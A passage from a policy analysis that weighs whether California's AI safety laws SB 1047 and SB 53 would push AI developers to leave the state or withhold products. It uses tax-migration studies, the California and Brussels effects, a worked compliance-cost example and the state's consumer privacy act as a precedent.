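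How concentrated the AI industry looks depends on the measure, and by workers and job postings it is fairly spread out. The property firm CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026) put the number of workers with AI skills in June 2026 at 98,699 in the Bay Area, 67,949 in the New York area and 29,840 in Dallas–Fort Worth. The Bay Area had only about 13 percent of the total for the United States and Canada. California had 15.7 percent of American AI job postings in 2024 and Texas had 8.8 percent, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

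Most people with AI skills already work outside California, so a company that left could find engineers. But these counts include people who apply AI at banks and consultancies, and the much smaller group who can train a frontier model is probably far more concentrated in California. CBRE's *Which markets have the most Tech Talent specializing in Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) found that AI specialists made up 26 percent of tech workers in the Bay Area and 17 percent in Austin.

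Money and successful companies are much more concentrated in the Bay Area than jobs are. According to CBRE, the region has attracted 80 percent of American venture funding for AI since 2020. The investor Elad Gil (2026) calculated in *Unicorn Market Cap 2026* that it held about 91 percent of the market value of private generative-AI companies worth over $1 billion.

There are signs of movement in the other direction. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* described San Francisco and San Jose as unmatched but found that AI activity was beginning to spread across the country. The Next Web's *New York has more tech workers than San Francisco* reported that the Bay Area lost 23,900 tech jobs of all kinds between 2022 and 2025, while New York gained 30,640. Staff and employers can gradually leave a leading cluster, and the Bay Area was losing ordinary tech jobs even as it attracted heavy AI investment.

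### How far taxes have moved similar people

Nobody has measured how AI researchers respond to safety laws. The nearest evidence comes from state taxes, which also make some states less attractive than others and change often enough for economists to study.

Moretti and Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, studied "star scientists", the 5 percent of American inventors with the most patents over the previous ten years. Home addresses on patents filed between 1976 and 2010 showed who had moved from one state to another. For every pair of states and every year with at least one such move, they estimated an equation that in simplified form reads:

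log(movers ÷ stayers) = η × (gap in log after-tax personal income rates) + η′ × (gap in log after-tax corporate income rates) + a constant for each pair of states

The constant accounts for whatever permanently draws people from one state to the other, such as California's weather or Silicon Valley itself, so the estimates are based on what happened after taxes changed. The long-run elasticity was 1.8 for personal income tax, meaning that a 1 percent rise in after-tax income in one state relative to another is associated with a 1.8 percent rise in the flow of scientists toward it. The elasticity for corporate income tax was 1.9.

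Those are large responses, but they apply to a small flow of people. Moretti and Wilson estimated that the same 1 percent change alters the number of star scientists living in a state by 0.4 percent a year. They estimated that New York's cut in its top income tax rate from 7.5 to 6.85 percent in 2006 brought in about three more star scientists a year, or 2.6 percent of the state's total over a decade. If SB 1047 had been as unwelcome to researchers as a 1 percent cut in take-home pay, California might at that rate have lost about 4 percent of them in ten years, a real loss but far from an exodus.

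States use formulas to divide up the taxable income of a company that operates in several of them. Under the older formulas, a company owes a state more tax if it employs more people there. Under a sales-only formula, only its sales in the state count, so moving staff out does not lower its tax. Moretti and Wilson found that corporate taxes had no effect on scientists' moves in the sales-only states. Companies seem to have understood that they could not escape the tax by moving their laboratories. This finding bears directly on the dispute between Wiener and a16z because a sales-only tax works like a market-based rule.

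California's tax increase of November 2012, Proposition 30, is a more local test. It raised the top rate on income over $1 million to 13.3 percent, the highest of any state. Rauh and Shyu (2019), in *Behavioral Responses to State Income Taxation of High Earners*, used the state's tax records to track who switched from resident to non-resident filing. Among people earning over $5 million, the departure rate rose from 1.5 percent after the 2011 tax year to 2.125 percent after 2012. Weighted by income, an extra 0.8 percent of top-bracket taxpayers left, equivalent to about 535 of 66,936 people.

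Within two years, the state had lost 60.9 percent of the revenue that the tax increase would otherwise have raised. Departures accounted for less than a tenth of this loss, and the rest came from people who stayed and reported less taxable income. Varner, Young and Prohofsky had earlier found negligible migration in the same records, so even the modest effect on departures is in dispute.

Tax studies probably overstate, in one respect, how much a safety law would encourage people and companies to leave. A scientist who moves to Texas stops paying California income tax on a salary earned there, but a developer that moves to Texas is still subject to SB 53 if it keeps selling in California. The law also costs individual engineers nothing, and some may prefer to work under it. In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) reports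 that a researcher at a top AI company told him safety colleagues seemed "broadly supportive" of SB 1047.

In other respects, tax studies may understate the risk that developers would leave. A tax rate is known, whereas SB 1047 would have exposed developers to damages of unknown size for events that had never happened. Tax studies also average over thousands of decisions, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. If the board of one of these companies decided to leave, thousands of jobs could go with it, whatever the average elasticity. I doubt any study of individuals can rule that out.

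### The companies that did move

Opponents can point to real departures, and Uber's is the most striking. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the state's testing permit, which cost $150 and required the holder to report crashes and times when a human had to take over. Uber argued that its cars did not need the permit because a person sat behind the wheel. A week later the Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of all 16 cars, and the next day Uber loaded them onto a truck for Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. Opponents can fairly ask whether a company that would leave over a $150 permit and its reporting rules would also leave over audits and fines in the tens of millions.

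Uber moved only 16 cars to Arizona, and its headquarters stayed in San Francisco. In March 2017 it obtained California's testing permit and resumed testing in the city. The permit requirement regulated an activity, testing on California's roads, so it did not apply to cars driven in Arizona. A year later one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, and Arizona suspended the company's testing.

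Driverless trucks are a better case for opponents because the loss lasted longer. For years California did not allow companies to test self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds on public roads, so the industry developed its routes in Texas and Arizona. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, and Texas gained the depots, the operating jobs and the early customers. California's motor vehicle department proposed lifting the ban only in April 2025. Even so, engineers could stay in California. Kodiak, another trucking developer, kept its headquarters in Mountain View while its trucks ran in Texas.

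Tesla's move to Texas shows that relocating a headquarters can reveal little about where a company's staff work. Musk threatened to leave California in May 2020, when Alameda County kept Tesla's Fremont factory closed during the pandemic. He announced the move to Austin in October 2021, citing expensive housing and a lack of room to grow. Tesla kept the factory, and in February 2023 it opened what it called its global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. It employed about 47,000 people in California at the time. Tesla gave no separate figure for engineers, but it had plainly kept engineering work in the state.

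California still lost something when Tesla moved. The company built a very large factory in Austin, and a count of people who left California doesn't include growth that happens elsewhere. Musk also had enough control to act on a grievance when a more cautious board might not have. A frontier developer with a similarly powerful founder could also move, even if it gained no legal benefit.

### Start-ups below the thresholds

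SB 1047's thresholds left out almost every start-up. The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) that start-ups were less likely to feel the effects, "at least in the near term".

Opponents replied that the thresholds do not reflect how start-ups work. Few start-ups train a large model. They build products on models that bigger companies rent out or give away, and Chamber of Progress pointed out that the bill regulated those models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that without open models "AI start-ups will just die". Lovely quoted the remark as an example of hyperbole. LeCun did exaggerate, but a law that does not apply to a start-up can still harm it if the law leads its supplier to raise prices or stop publishing weights.

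That harm gives the start-up no reason to leave California, however, because it would be just as badly off in Austin. A founder would gain by moving only if developers withheld models from Californians but supplied everyone else. The claim that dependent start-ups would flee therefore rests on the separate prediction that developers would withhold their models.

Founders who plan to train frontier models themselves have more reason to think about location. Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, raised about $2 billion in 2025, many times SB 1047's cost threshold. Such a company has few employees to move in its first month and could start in Seattle or New York. SB 53 gives it less reason to do so, because the law's fullest duties apply only once annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

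A new company still needs investors, and PitchBook's *Differentiating VC Returns by Series Across US Regions* (2026) describes founders coming to the Bay Area for a chance to raise capital that they cannot find elsewhere. But regulation could still deter founders by damaging the state's reputation, even if they never read the law. CalChamber's *2025 Business Issues Privacy and Cybersecurity Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned, after the veto, that regulating development creates a "hostile environment for innovation" and drives investment to other hubs. Even small deterrents could matter if, as Center for American Entrepreneurship's *California AI Bill is Wrongheaded and Threatens American Innovation* (2024) argued, new businesses account for virtually all net job creation.

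Investment has not shifted away from the Bay Area so far. The region received 52.6 percent of the world's AI start-up funding in 2023 and 60 percent in 2025, according to Crunchbase data in The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025* (2026). Its share of deals rose too, from 16.6 to 22 percent. In the first half of 2026 it received $319.4 billion, about 77 percent of all American venture investment, while New York received 6 percent, according to *The Founder Boom*, a guide for founders by the venture firm Mayfield.

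These totals are a poor measure of funding for new companies, because a few enormous rounds dominate them. SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) reported that giant AI deals accounted for almost all of the increase in American venture funding in that half-year. Pre-seed funding, which companies raise at the very start, is more informative. California's share of it rose from 42.9 to 52 percent in a year, according to Carta's *Six ways the map of U.S. pre-seed funding shifted* (2026), though Austin also grew fast and rose to third among American metropolitan areas. These figures suggest that confidence in California has not collapsed. They cannot show what SB 1047 would have done, because it was vetoed, and the veto may have reassured some investors.

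### The economic study against SB 1047

In August 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce publicized Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024). The study, a slide deck, is dated three days before Wiener's main amendments, so it assessed a harsher bill than the one Newsom vetoed.

The deck's argument has three steps: California has a large and valuable AI industry, SB 1047 would make liability uncertain, and therefore much of the industry would leave. The deck documents the first step at length and gives some support for the second. It offers no estimate of compliance costs, no past case and no rate of departure to support the third. Encina Advisors wrote that moving to another state "could be attractive" because other American cities have AI clusters and lower costs than overseas locations, but the conclusion replaces "could" with "will". The deck doesn't address whether the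 bill would still apply to a company that moved but kept selling to Californians.

Its best evidence on liability was 2023 research on a way to bypass the safeguards of several leading chatbots at once. A developer that knew of such attacks might well hesitate to declare that its model posed no unreasonable risk. This was a serious objection to the bill, but it applied equally to a Texas developer with customers in California.

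The evidence about start-ups was weaker. Encina Advisors quoted a16z's questions from June about whether the $100 million threshold included data purchases and researchers' salaries. It included neither, because the bill counted only the cost of computing power. The deck also warned that more start-ups would cross the computing threshold as hardware improved, but it didn't mention that a newly trained model had to cross the cost threshold too. Cheaper computing would have let a start-up perform more operations before reaching $100 million.

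The economic figures need care, too. The study presents 111,259 jobs as one "AI-related industry", but they belong to a statistical category that covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology. This category includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but also many laboratories that have nothing to do with AI. The study also gives the rise in capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32 percent, when it is 132 percent. The error understates the growth, so it does not help the study's case, but it suggests that nobody checked the numbers closely.

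Even taken at face value, the figures suggest that workers have strong reasons to stay in the area. Dividing the $1.86 billion of income tax by the number of jobs gives about $16,700 a year for each worker, who would save most or all of it by moving to Texas. These people were paying that much to live in California before anyone proposed SB 1047. If 10 percent of them left, the state would lose about $186 million a year in income tax. If 0.8 percent left, in line with the extra departures that Rauh and Shyu found after the 2012 tax increase, it would lose about $15 million.

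## Complying everywhere, splitting the product or withholding it

A developer that moves to another state is still subject to a market-based rule if it serves Californians. It can follow the rule for all its customers, follow it only in California and sell a different version elsewhere, or withhold the product from Californians. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) analyzed the same choice for companies facing the European Union's draft AI Act. They drew it as two decisions, whether to stay in the market and whether to sell one version or two, but noted that a company makes both at once.

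A simplified form of their reasoning needs five yearly amounts:

- P is the profit the developer earns from Californians before it pays for the law.
- C is the cost of complying for Californian customers.
- L is the expected liability, meaning each possible fine or damages award multiplied by its probability.
- E is the extra cost of following the rule for everyone else, including any sales lost because the compliant version is worse.
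- D is the cost of running two versions.

| Choice | When it pays best |
|---|---|
| Follow the rule everywhere | E ≤ D, and C + L + E ≤ P |
| Follow it only in California | D < E, and C + L + D ≤ P |
| Withhold the product | C + L + (the smaller of D and E) > P |

C and L should include only costs the developer would avoid by withholding the product. For a lab in San Francisco, that excludes the cost of SB 1047's training duties, which would have applied even if it withheld the product.

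P is the developer's profit in the state from one product, not from its whole business there. A new voice feature may earn almost nothing in its first months, so a developer loses little by leaving California out of the launch. It loses much more by withdrawing its main chatbot. Delaying a launch in the state costs even less than skipping it, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected some companies to launch outside the EU first and pay for compliance later.

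E can even be negative. If customers in Texas see compliance as a sign of quality, the developer gains by offering them the compliant version too.

### How a Californian rule spreads

*Trading up* (Vogel, 1995) describes the California effect, the spread of strict Californian standards to other places. *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S.* (Ma and Woods, 2022), a radio report, gives Vogel's examples, which include efficiency rules for appliances, labels for hazardous materials and, above all, limits on car emissions. Companies that want to sell in California have to meet its standard, and many find it cheaper to make everything to that standard than to run two production lines. Once they have paid for the change, they have a reason to lobby other governments to impose the same rule on competitors that never sold in California.

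The evidence for the effect is mixed, and cars may be an unusually favorable case for it. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found support for it among developing countries that export cars and car parts to places with stricter emission standards. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, compared what industries in different American states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994, and found that California had at best a minor influence on other states.

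The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU sets rules for much of the world through its market alone, without needing treaties. Her *Exporting Standards* (2014) gave five conditions for a government's rules to spread this way. The government needs a large market, the capacity to make and enforce rules, and the political will to make strict ones. It also has to regulate something that cannot move away, and companies must find it impossible or too expensive to follow different rules in different places.

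A market matters more to a company that makes a larger share of its sales there. American carmakers sold almost no cars in Europe, so an EU rule on recyclable parts and toxic metals barely affected them. Japanese and Korean carmakers had many European customers and adapted. The leading American AI developers are closer to the Japanese carmakers' position, because California produces about 14 percent of US economic output and its software companies are natural customers for AI. A foreign developer with few paying customers in California could ignore the state more easily.

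SB 1047 would have given California much more regulatory capacity than SB 53 does. *Even Giants* (2022) defines this capacity as the ability to write, monitor and enforce market rules. SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, to approve the state's regulations. The attorney general could also have asked a court to stop a release. Bradford considers the power to exclude a company from the market essential, because a company that loses little by ignoring a rule has little reason to change. SB 53 has no such board, and a fine of $1 million is minor for a company with billions in revenue. Developers may still obey SB 53, because publishing a framework costs little and breaking a published promise is embarrassing.

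A rule also has to be stricter than what companies already do. SB 1047 was stricter than the rules in other American states, but the EU has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reports that developers that sign the code must write a safety framework and keep a model off the market if they judge its risks unacceptable. Those developers would pay less to meet a similar Californian duty, and some of what looks like a California effect may be due to the EU.

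Bradford's fourth condition is the most useful for the flight argument. She argues that capital can leave Europe to escape a tax on financial transactions, whereas consumers will not leave to escape a product standard. Market-based rules are therefore harder to escape by moving than activity-based ones. Siegmann and Anderljung warned that if the EU regulated research and development even when a company released nothing, research would probably move out. SB 1047 came close to this by imposing duties before training, so the warning supports opponents' case against that part of the bill, but it gives much less support to a case against SB 53.

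### Which duties a developer can split

In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that the fifth condition, indivisibility, matters most in her theory. Some conduct is legally indivisible. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, American approval did not help, because two companies cannot merge everywhere except Europe. Other products are divisible in principle but expensive to divide, so Dow Chemical made all its production comply with EU chemicals rules. Divisible cases are also common. Film distributors put regional codes on DVDs, and a multinational company can easily pay different minimum wages in different countries.

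How easily a developer can offer different versions of an AI model in different places depends on how early in production a rule requires a change. A developer gathers data, trains a model, fine-tunes and tests it, and then builds an interface. Changes to the interface are cheap to confine to one place. Tesla, in Siegmann and Anderljung's example, used a software update to reduce the functions of its Autopilot system in Europe and left cars elsewhere unchanged. But if the versions must differ in their training, the developer has to train two models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that training a frontier model in 2024 would cost about $1 billion, and the trend pointed to $10 billion for the next generation, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

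| Duty | Can a developer follow it for California alone? |
|---|---|
| Secure the model during training | No, because all users share one set of weights |
| Write and follow a safety protocol for training | No, because it protects everyone who later uses the model |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | No, because the results describe the model wherever people use it |
| Publish a framework or report | No, because anyone can read it |
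| Report incidents to the state | Yes, although the incidents may happen anywhere |
| Filter dangerous answers | Yes, if the filter runs on the developer's servers |
| Label a chatbot or switch off a feature | Yes |

Developers also cannot limit their compliance with training-data rules to one market. Developers that sign the EU code promise to respect websites' restrictions on data collection everywhere, so Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that OpenAI could not train on a pirate site in Ukraine and then sell the model in Europe.

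Opponents and supporters can both use this point. Indivisibility makes D so large that a separate Californian version is ruled out, so the developer must either follow the rule everywhere or withhold the product. If the rule requires tests and documents, E is close to zero because the developer has already done the work for California, so it follows the rule everywhere. If the rule makes the model less useful, E includes lost sales in every other state and abroad. If SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk had required a developer to remove a profitable capability, leaving California might have cost less than weakening the product worldwide, provided that the ban stopped applying once the developer had left the market.

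### Finding the Californians

A developer has to know which users are in California to withhold a product from them or offer them a separate version. Geoblocking, which means refusing a service to people in a particular place, usually relies on the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. An IP address shows a user's country fairly reliably, but the state less so. A phone may seem to be wherever its network joins the wider internet, and an office worker in Los Angeles may seem to be at the company's data center in Virginia. Users can also appear to be in another state, such as Nevada, by using a virtual private network.

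Even a small error rate in checking users' locations would shut out many people the developer wanted to serve, because most Americans live outside California. Suppose a chatbot has 40 million American users, 6 million of them in California, and the check wrongly locates 2 percent of each group. About 120,000 Californians would still get in, and 680,000 people in other states would lose the service. Billing addresses and phone location data would reduce the errors, but some customers would give up rather than share them. Online betting companies locate customers state by state, so the task is feasible.

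Siegmann and Anderljung expected the cost of locating users to be low, because a good-faith effort would probably satisfy European law, but to rise if regulators punished mistakes severely. A developer that blocked California IP and billing addresses could also argue in court that it had not deliberately dealt with the few residents who got through.

Business customers are harder to separate by state. A New York bank may buy access for 20,000 employees, of whom 2,000 work in Los Angeles. Many companies also build a model into their own products, so requests reach the developer through the customer's servers and the developer may never learn where the user is. A contract could forbid use in California, but the bank would then have to police its own staff. SB 1047 would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability to customers in exchange for access, so the developer could not have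 used such terms to make the bank carry the legal risk. The bank might well prefer a rival whose model all its offices could use. Withholding a model from California could therefore cost a developer much more than its sales at Californian addresses.

None of these methods works for published weights, and a license that excludes Californians would not stop them from downloading a copy. The developer has to follow the rule for everyone or stop publishing. It also earns little directly from free downloads, so even a moderate compliance cost or liability risk may exceed the benefit of publishing. Opponents' argument is therefore stronger for open models than for paid services.

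### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a hypothetical developer has $20 billion of yearly revenue in the United States, including $3 billion (15 percent) from Californians. It keeps 40 percent of that $3 billion after the cost of serving them, so P is $1.2 billion. (Siegmann and Anderljung cite investors who put AI companies' average margin at 50 to 60 percent.) It trains one new model a year, using $1 billion of computing power. Its staff work outside California, and the example assumes that withholding would free it from SB 1047 entirely.

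A study for the European Commission estimated that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would raise development costs by up to 17 percent, according to Siegmann and Anderljung. Applying that percentage to the computing bill gives a rough upper figure of $170 million for C, the cost of compliance. This is probably too high for SB 1047, because leading developers already did some of what it required.

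SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would be $100 million. If the developer puts the chance of that fine at 5 percent a year, its expected liability is $5 million a year. Following the rules for customers elsewhere costs another $10 million, and a separate model for California costs $1 billion.

| Millions of dollars a year | Follow everywhere | Two models | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian profit before the law | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
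| Compliance | −170 | −170 | 0 |
| Expected fines | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Extending compliance to other customers | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second model | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Profit left | 1,015 | 25 | 0 |

The developer follows the rules everywhere. Withholding would pay only if compliance cost more than $1.185 billion a year, about seven times the assumed figure and more than the computing bill for the model. Even if the developer expected to pay the $300 million maximum fine for a repeat violation every year, the break-even compliance cost would be $890 million. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that the few developers covered by a different safety requirement have the resources to bear its cost.

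A company with weaker sales could decide the opposite. Suppose a newer company spends just over $100 million on computing and has $400 million in American revenue, with the same Californian share but a margin of 20 percent. It would earn $12 million a year from Californians and pay about $17 million to comply, so it would withhold its product from California unless it expected its business there to grow soon.

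### What uncapped damages change

SB 1047 capped the fines but not the damages that the attorney general could seek. In the first example, the developer has $1.015 billion of Californian profit left after its other costs. An additional yearly risk of about 2 percent of having to pay $50 billion in damages would cancel out that profit, as would a risk of about 10 percent of having to pay $10 billion. An award of $500 million, the lowest damage figure in the bill's definition of critical harm, would not make withholding the product more profitable even if the developer were certain to pay it every year.

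Uncapped damages are the best reason to think SB 1047 might have led a large developer to withhold its models. No one knows whether the probability of owing such damages is 2 percent, which would favor withholding, or 0.02 percent, which would favor staying. Directors may also refuse a small chance of ruin even when the average result favors staying.

But withholding would remove only some of this risk. A developer can already be sued for negligence when its product injures someone, and SB 1047 left those other laws in place. A criminal in Nevada could use a model to attack a hospital in Sacramento even if Californians could not subscribe to it. If withholding avoided only 15 percent of the expected damages, the yearly risk of a $50 billion award would have to reach about 13.5 percent for withholding to save the developer money. And a developer that expected to cause a $50 billion disaster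 about once in 50 years would have good reason not to release the model anywhere.

A company also cannot pay more than it has, so a $50 billion award against a company worth $5 billion is in practice a $5 billion loss. Uncapped damages should therefore worry Google more than a young start-up.

California's *SB 53* relies on a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A hundred violations in a year would cost the developer in the first example at most $100 million, far too little to make withholding the product worthwhile.

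### Two objections that pull against each other

Opponents have also complained that California would end up regulating AI for the whole country. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, expected SB 1047 to become a "de facto standard" for American AI legislation if Congress did not act. R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* named the California effect as the danger after Newsom signed SB 53. It argued that all American technology companies were becoming "de facto subject to California's laws" and asked Congress to preempt most state regulation of AI. (It also said that SB 53 lets state agencies decide whether new products are safe, which the law does not do.)

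The objection that Texans will have to live under California's rules conflicts with the flight argument, because the two predictions cannot both come true for the same company, product and rule. If the rules reach everyone because no developer can afford to give up the California market, developers cannot escape them by leaving.

Both could be true of different companies. The large developer in the example would follow SB 1047 nationwide, while the weaker seller would withhold its product from California. Californians would then have fewer products to choose from, and people elsewhere would still use leading models made under California's rules. This could strengthen the largest companies, an outcome that opponents of the bill often said they wanted to avoid.

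A company could also respond differently to different parts of one law. It might meet the release duties for all its customers but move its researchers to Seattle to avoid the duties that apply before training. California would then lose research jobs while its rules for releasing models spread across the country. This is the most plausible way to reconcile the objections, but the activity-based duties would have to be costly enough to justify the move, or at least to influence where the company opens its next office. SB 1047 might have had such duties, but SB 53 does not.

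For leading developers with large Californian sales, the complaint about national reach is more convincing than the flight argument. It holds even if no developer leaves, and it raises a fair question about democracy, since people in Ohio cannot vote for California's legislators. Supporters of the laws can reply that Ohio's voters are represented in Congress, which could replace California's rules.

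## Privacy law: what companies did when California acted first

Senator Scott Wiener dismissed OpenAI's warning in August 2024. The technology industry had made the same argument when California passed its data privacy law, he said in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), "with that fear never materializing". He meant the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which lets Californians find out what personal information a company holds about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale.

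Privacy law is a natural comparison because California acted first among the states, Congress had passed no general privacy law, and many of the companies with the most to lose had their headquarters in California. But Wiener claimed both that the industry predicted an exodus in 2018 and that none followed. The first claim is harder to support than the second.

### Whom the privacy act covers

The California Consumer Privacy Act began as a ballot initiative. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, spent about $3 million on it, according to the law professor Eric Goldman in *A Privacy Bomb Is About to Be Dropped on the California Economy*. Legislators offered him a somewhat weaker bill if he withdrew the initiative, and they passed the bill unanimously on 28 June 2018. It took effect on 1 January 2020. Voters strengthened it that November, and most of their changes took effect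 in 2023.

The act applies to a "business", which the California Legislature's *CA AB874*, an amending bill of 2019, defined as a for-profit entity that collects consumers' personal information, decides why and how to process it, and "does business in the State of California". It also has to meet one of three thresholds. In the original act these were:

- annual revenue above $25 million
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices a year
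- earning at least half its revenue from selling personal information

Voters raised the second threshold to 100,000 consumers or households. The first, the revenue threshold, is now $26.6 million, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. It applies to worldwide revenue. The state attorney general, quoted in National Law Review, responded to a request to count only Californian revenue by saying that such a limit would be inconsistent with the act.

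The act does not define "doing business" for a company based elsewhere. The law firm Jackson Lewis advises that selling online to Californians or employing remote workers in California may be enough. A company that moves from San Jose to Reno and keeps its Californian customers therefore has the same duties as before.

The California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* explains that companies owe those duties only to California residents, who keep their rights while traveling. The privacy act also exempts data that a company collects or sells entirely outside California. A San Francisco company with no customers in California therefore owes very little under the act, mostly to its own Californian staff. SB 1047 had no such residency limit and no exemption for business done entirely outside the state.

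### What opponents predicted in 2018

Google, Facebook, AT&T, Microsoft, Amazon and Verizon each gave a six-figure sum to the main campaign against the initiative, according to The Intercept's *Google and Facebook Are Quietly Fighting California's Privacy Rights Initiative, Emails Reveal* (2018). Facebook stopped giving in April 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of its data, but its lobbyist still joined calls about how to weaken the measure.

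In a statement that May, the campaign, called the Committee to Protect California Jobs (2018), said the measure "disconnects California" and would end up "cutting off Californians from convenient services". The campaign was predicting that companies would withhold services from Californians, and it did not mention relocation. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, called the initiative a "direct threat to California's technology leadership" and to 1.7 million technology workers, according to IVN's *Silicon Valley, Health Insurers Say Privacy Measure a "Direct Threat To California"* (2018). The harm the group described was the burden of compliance on companies in the state.

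Other forecasts were about cost. R Street Institute's *Will consumer privacy initiatives slow the internet economy?* predicted significant costs for both small websites and large internet companies. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office (2017) had said the initiative would raise affected companies' costs and reduce their revenue, by an amount it could not estimate.

Goldman wrote that companies would probably change how they treated people outside California too, because building a separate version of a service for each state is expensive. That is close to the opposite of flight, and it was part of the reason he objected to the act. Justin Brookman of Consumers Union, who supported the initiative, made the same forecast to KQED and welcomed it.

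None of these statements predicted that companies would leave the state. The closest was a 2019 warning from the trade group TechNet that California businesses would be at a disadvantage to those that did not operate there. Wiener was already a state senator in 2018 and may have heard in a hearing or from a lobbyist that companies would leave, but he named nobody who had said so. The privacy act is therefore a fair test of whether companies withhold services when California regulates them, but it provides little evidence of failed predictions about relocation.

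### What companies did

Microsoft announced in November 2019, before the act took effect, that it would extend the act's core rights to all its customers in the United States. The company had helped pay for the campaign against the initiative, and its lobbyist was part of the coalition that sought to weaken the bill. A company may oppose a law because it would prefer no rule, yet later follow that law nationwide because doing so is cheaper than handling Californians' data separately.

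Facebook, by contrast, treated Californians separately in part of its business. In 2020 it introduced a setting called Limited Data Use, which restricted how it processed data advertisers sent it about people in California. Advertisers could tell Facebook that a customer was Californian or let Facebook determine the customer's location.

*Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence of how common each choice was. The researchers visited 1,016 websites twice a month from January to July 2023, each time from California, Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Illinois, and looked for the link that lets people refuse the sale of their data. By the end, 581 sites showed the link in at least one state. Most of those showed it in all five, including Illinois, which had no comparable law, and some showed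 it in only a few.

Tran and colleagues recorded whether the link was there but did not test whether someone in Illinois could use it to opt out. A site may display the link everywhere because that is the easiest way to build a page, yet still refuse requests from outside California. The figures are therefore good evidence that companies showed the link to people in other states, but weaker evidence that they gave those people the same rights.

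Many companies kept serving Californians without complying with the California Consumer Privacy Act. Of the 496 sites that the act probably covered, 147 had no opt-out link at the end of July 2023, three and a half years after it took effect. Fewer than 30 percent of the sites without a link said that they did not sell personal information. Some of the rest offered another way to opt out, and some did not mention the right at all. Noncompliance is thus a fourth option besides complying, withholding services and leaving the state, and it may be the cheapest where enforcement is light. Consumers can sue only over certain data breaches, and the attorney general and the state privacy agency have to enforce everything else. It would be much harder for a few closely watched AI developers to hide a missing safety framework.

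No major consumer service appears to have cut off Californians because of the state's privacy act. Other states copied the act. Virginia and Colorado passed privacy laws in 2021, and at least 19 states, including California, now have a general consumer privacy law. Many of the copies are weaker. For example, California prescribes the wording of the opt-out link, while Virginia and Utah let companies choose it.

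Some large companies did leave California after the act took effect. Oracle and Hewlett Packard Enterprise both announced in December 2020 that they were moving their headquarters to Texas. Neither company blamed the privacy act, and moving did not exempt either from it. The departures are also hard to attribute to the act because it took effect about ten weeks before the pandemic closed offices across the state and many technology workers moved away.

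That coincidence may help explain why no published study seems to have measured whether the act made companies leave California or kept new ones from forming there. The act's design also makes this hard to measure, because economists would normally compare companies inside the state with similar ones outside it, and the act covers both groups if they have Californian customers.

The closest research, *Privacy Laws and Value of Personal Data* (Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet, 2021), examines which companies gained after the act. It studied 11,436 companies with products for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and compared those that already had a lot of their own customer data with those that had little and so depended more on buying it. After the act, customer ratings of the first group's products rose by up to 14 percent relative to the second group's. Among publicly traded companies, those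 with their own data gained about 18 percent in value.

Canayaz and colleagues measured a company's data by how much customer feedback its products had received before the act. That is close to a measure of popularity, and popular products might have outperformed others even without the act. If the result holds, it suggests that a law aimed at large holders of data can protect them from smaller rivals. It is not evidence that either group moved.

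### The $55 billion estimate

Opponents often cite the state's own figure for the cost of the act. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, a study for the attorney general, Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019) estimated that companies in California would spend about $55 billion on initial compliance, or 1.8 percent of the state's economic output. They called this a "back of the envelope" figure and an upper bound.

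The cost estimate relied on a survey of companies with more than 500 employees by TrustArc, a privacy compliance firm. It used the survey to assume a cost for companies of each size, and it assumed that the act would cover 75 percent of all businesses in California.

| Employees | Assumed initial cost per company |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | $50,000 |
| 20 to 100 | $100,000 |
| 100 to 500 | $450,000 |
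| More than 500 | $2 million |

The 9,858 companies with more than 500 employees account for about $20 billion of the $55 billion total. More than half of the total comes from companies with fewer than 100 employees, and TrustArc had surveyed none of those. The average of $2 million for the largest companies also looks high. Only 19 percent of the companies surveyed expected to spend more than $1 million, and only 4 percent expected to spend more than $5 million. For the average to reach $2 million, that top 4 percent would have had to spend roughly $30 million each.

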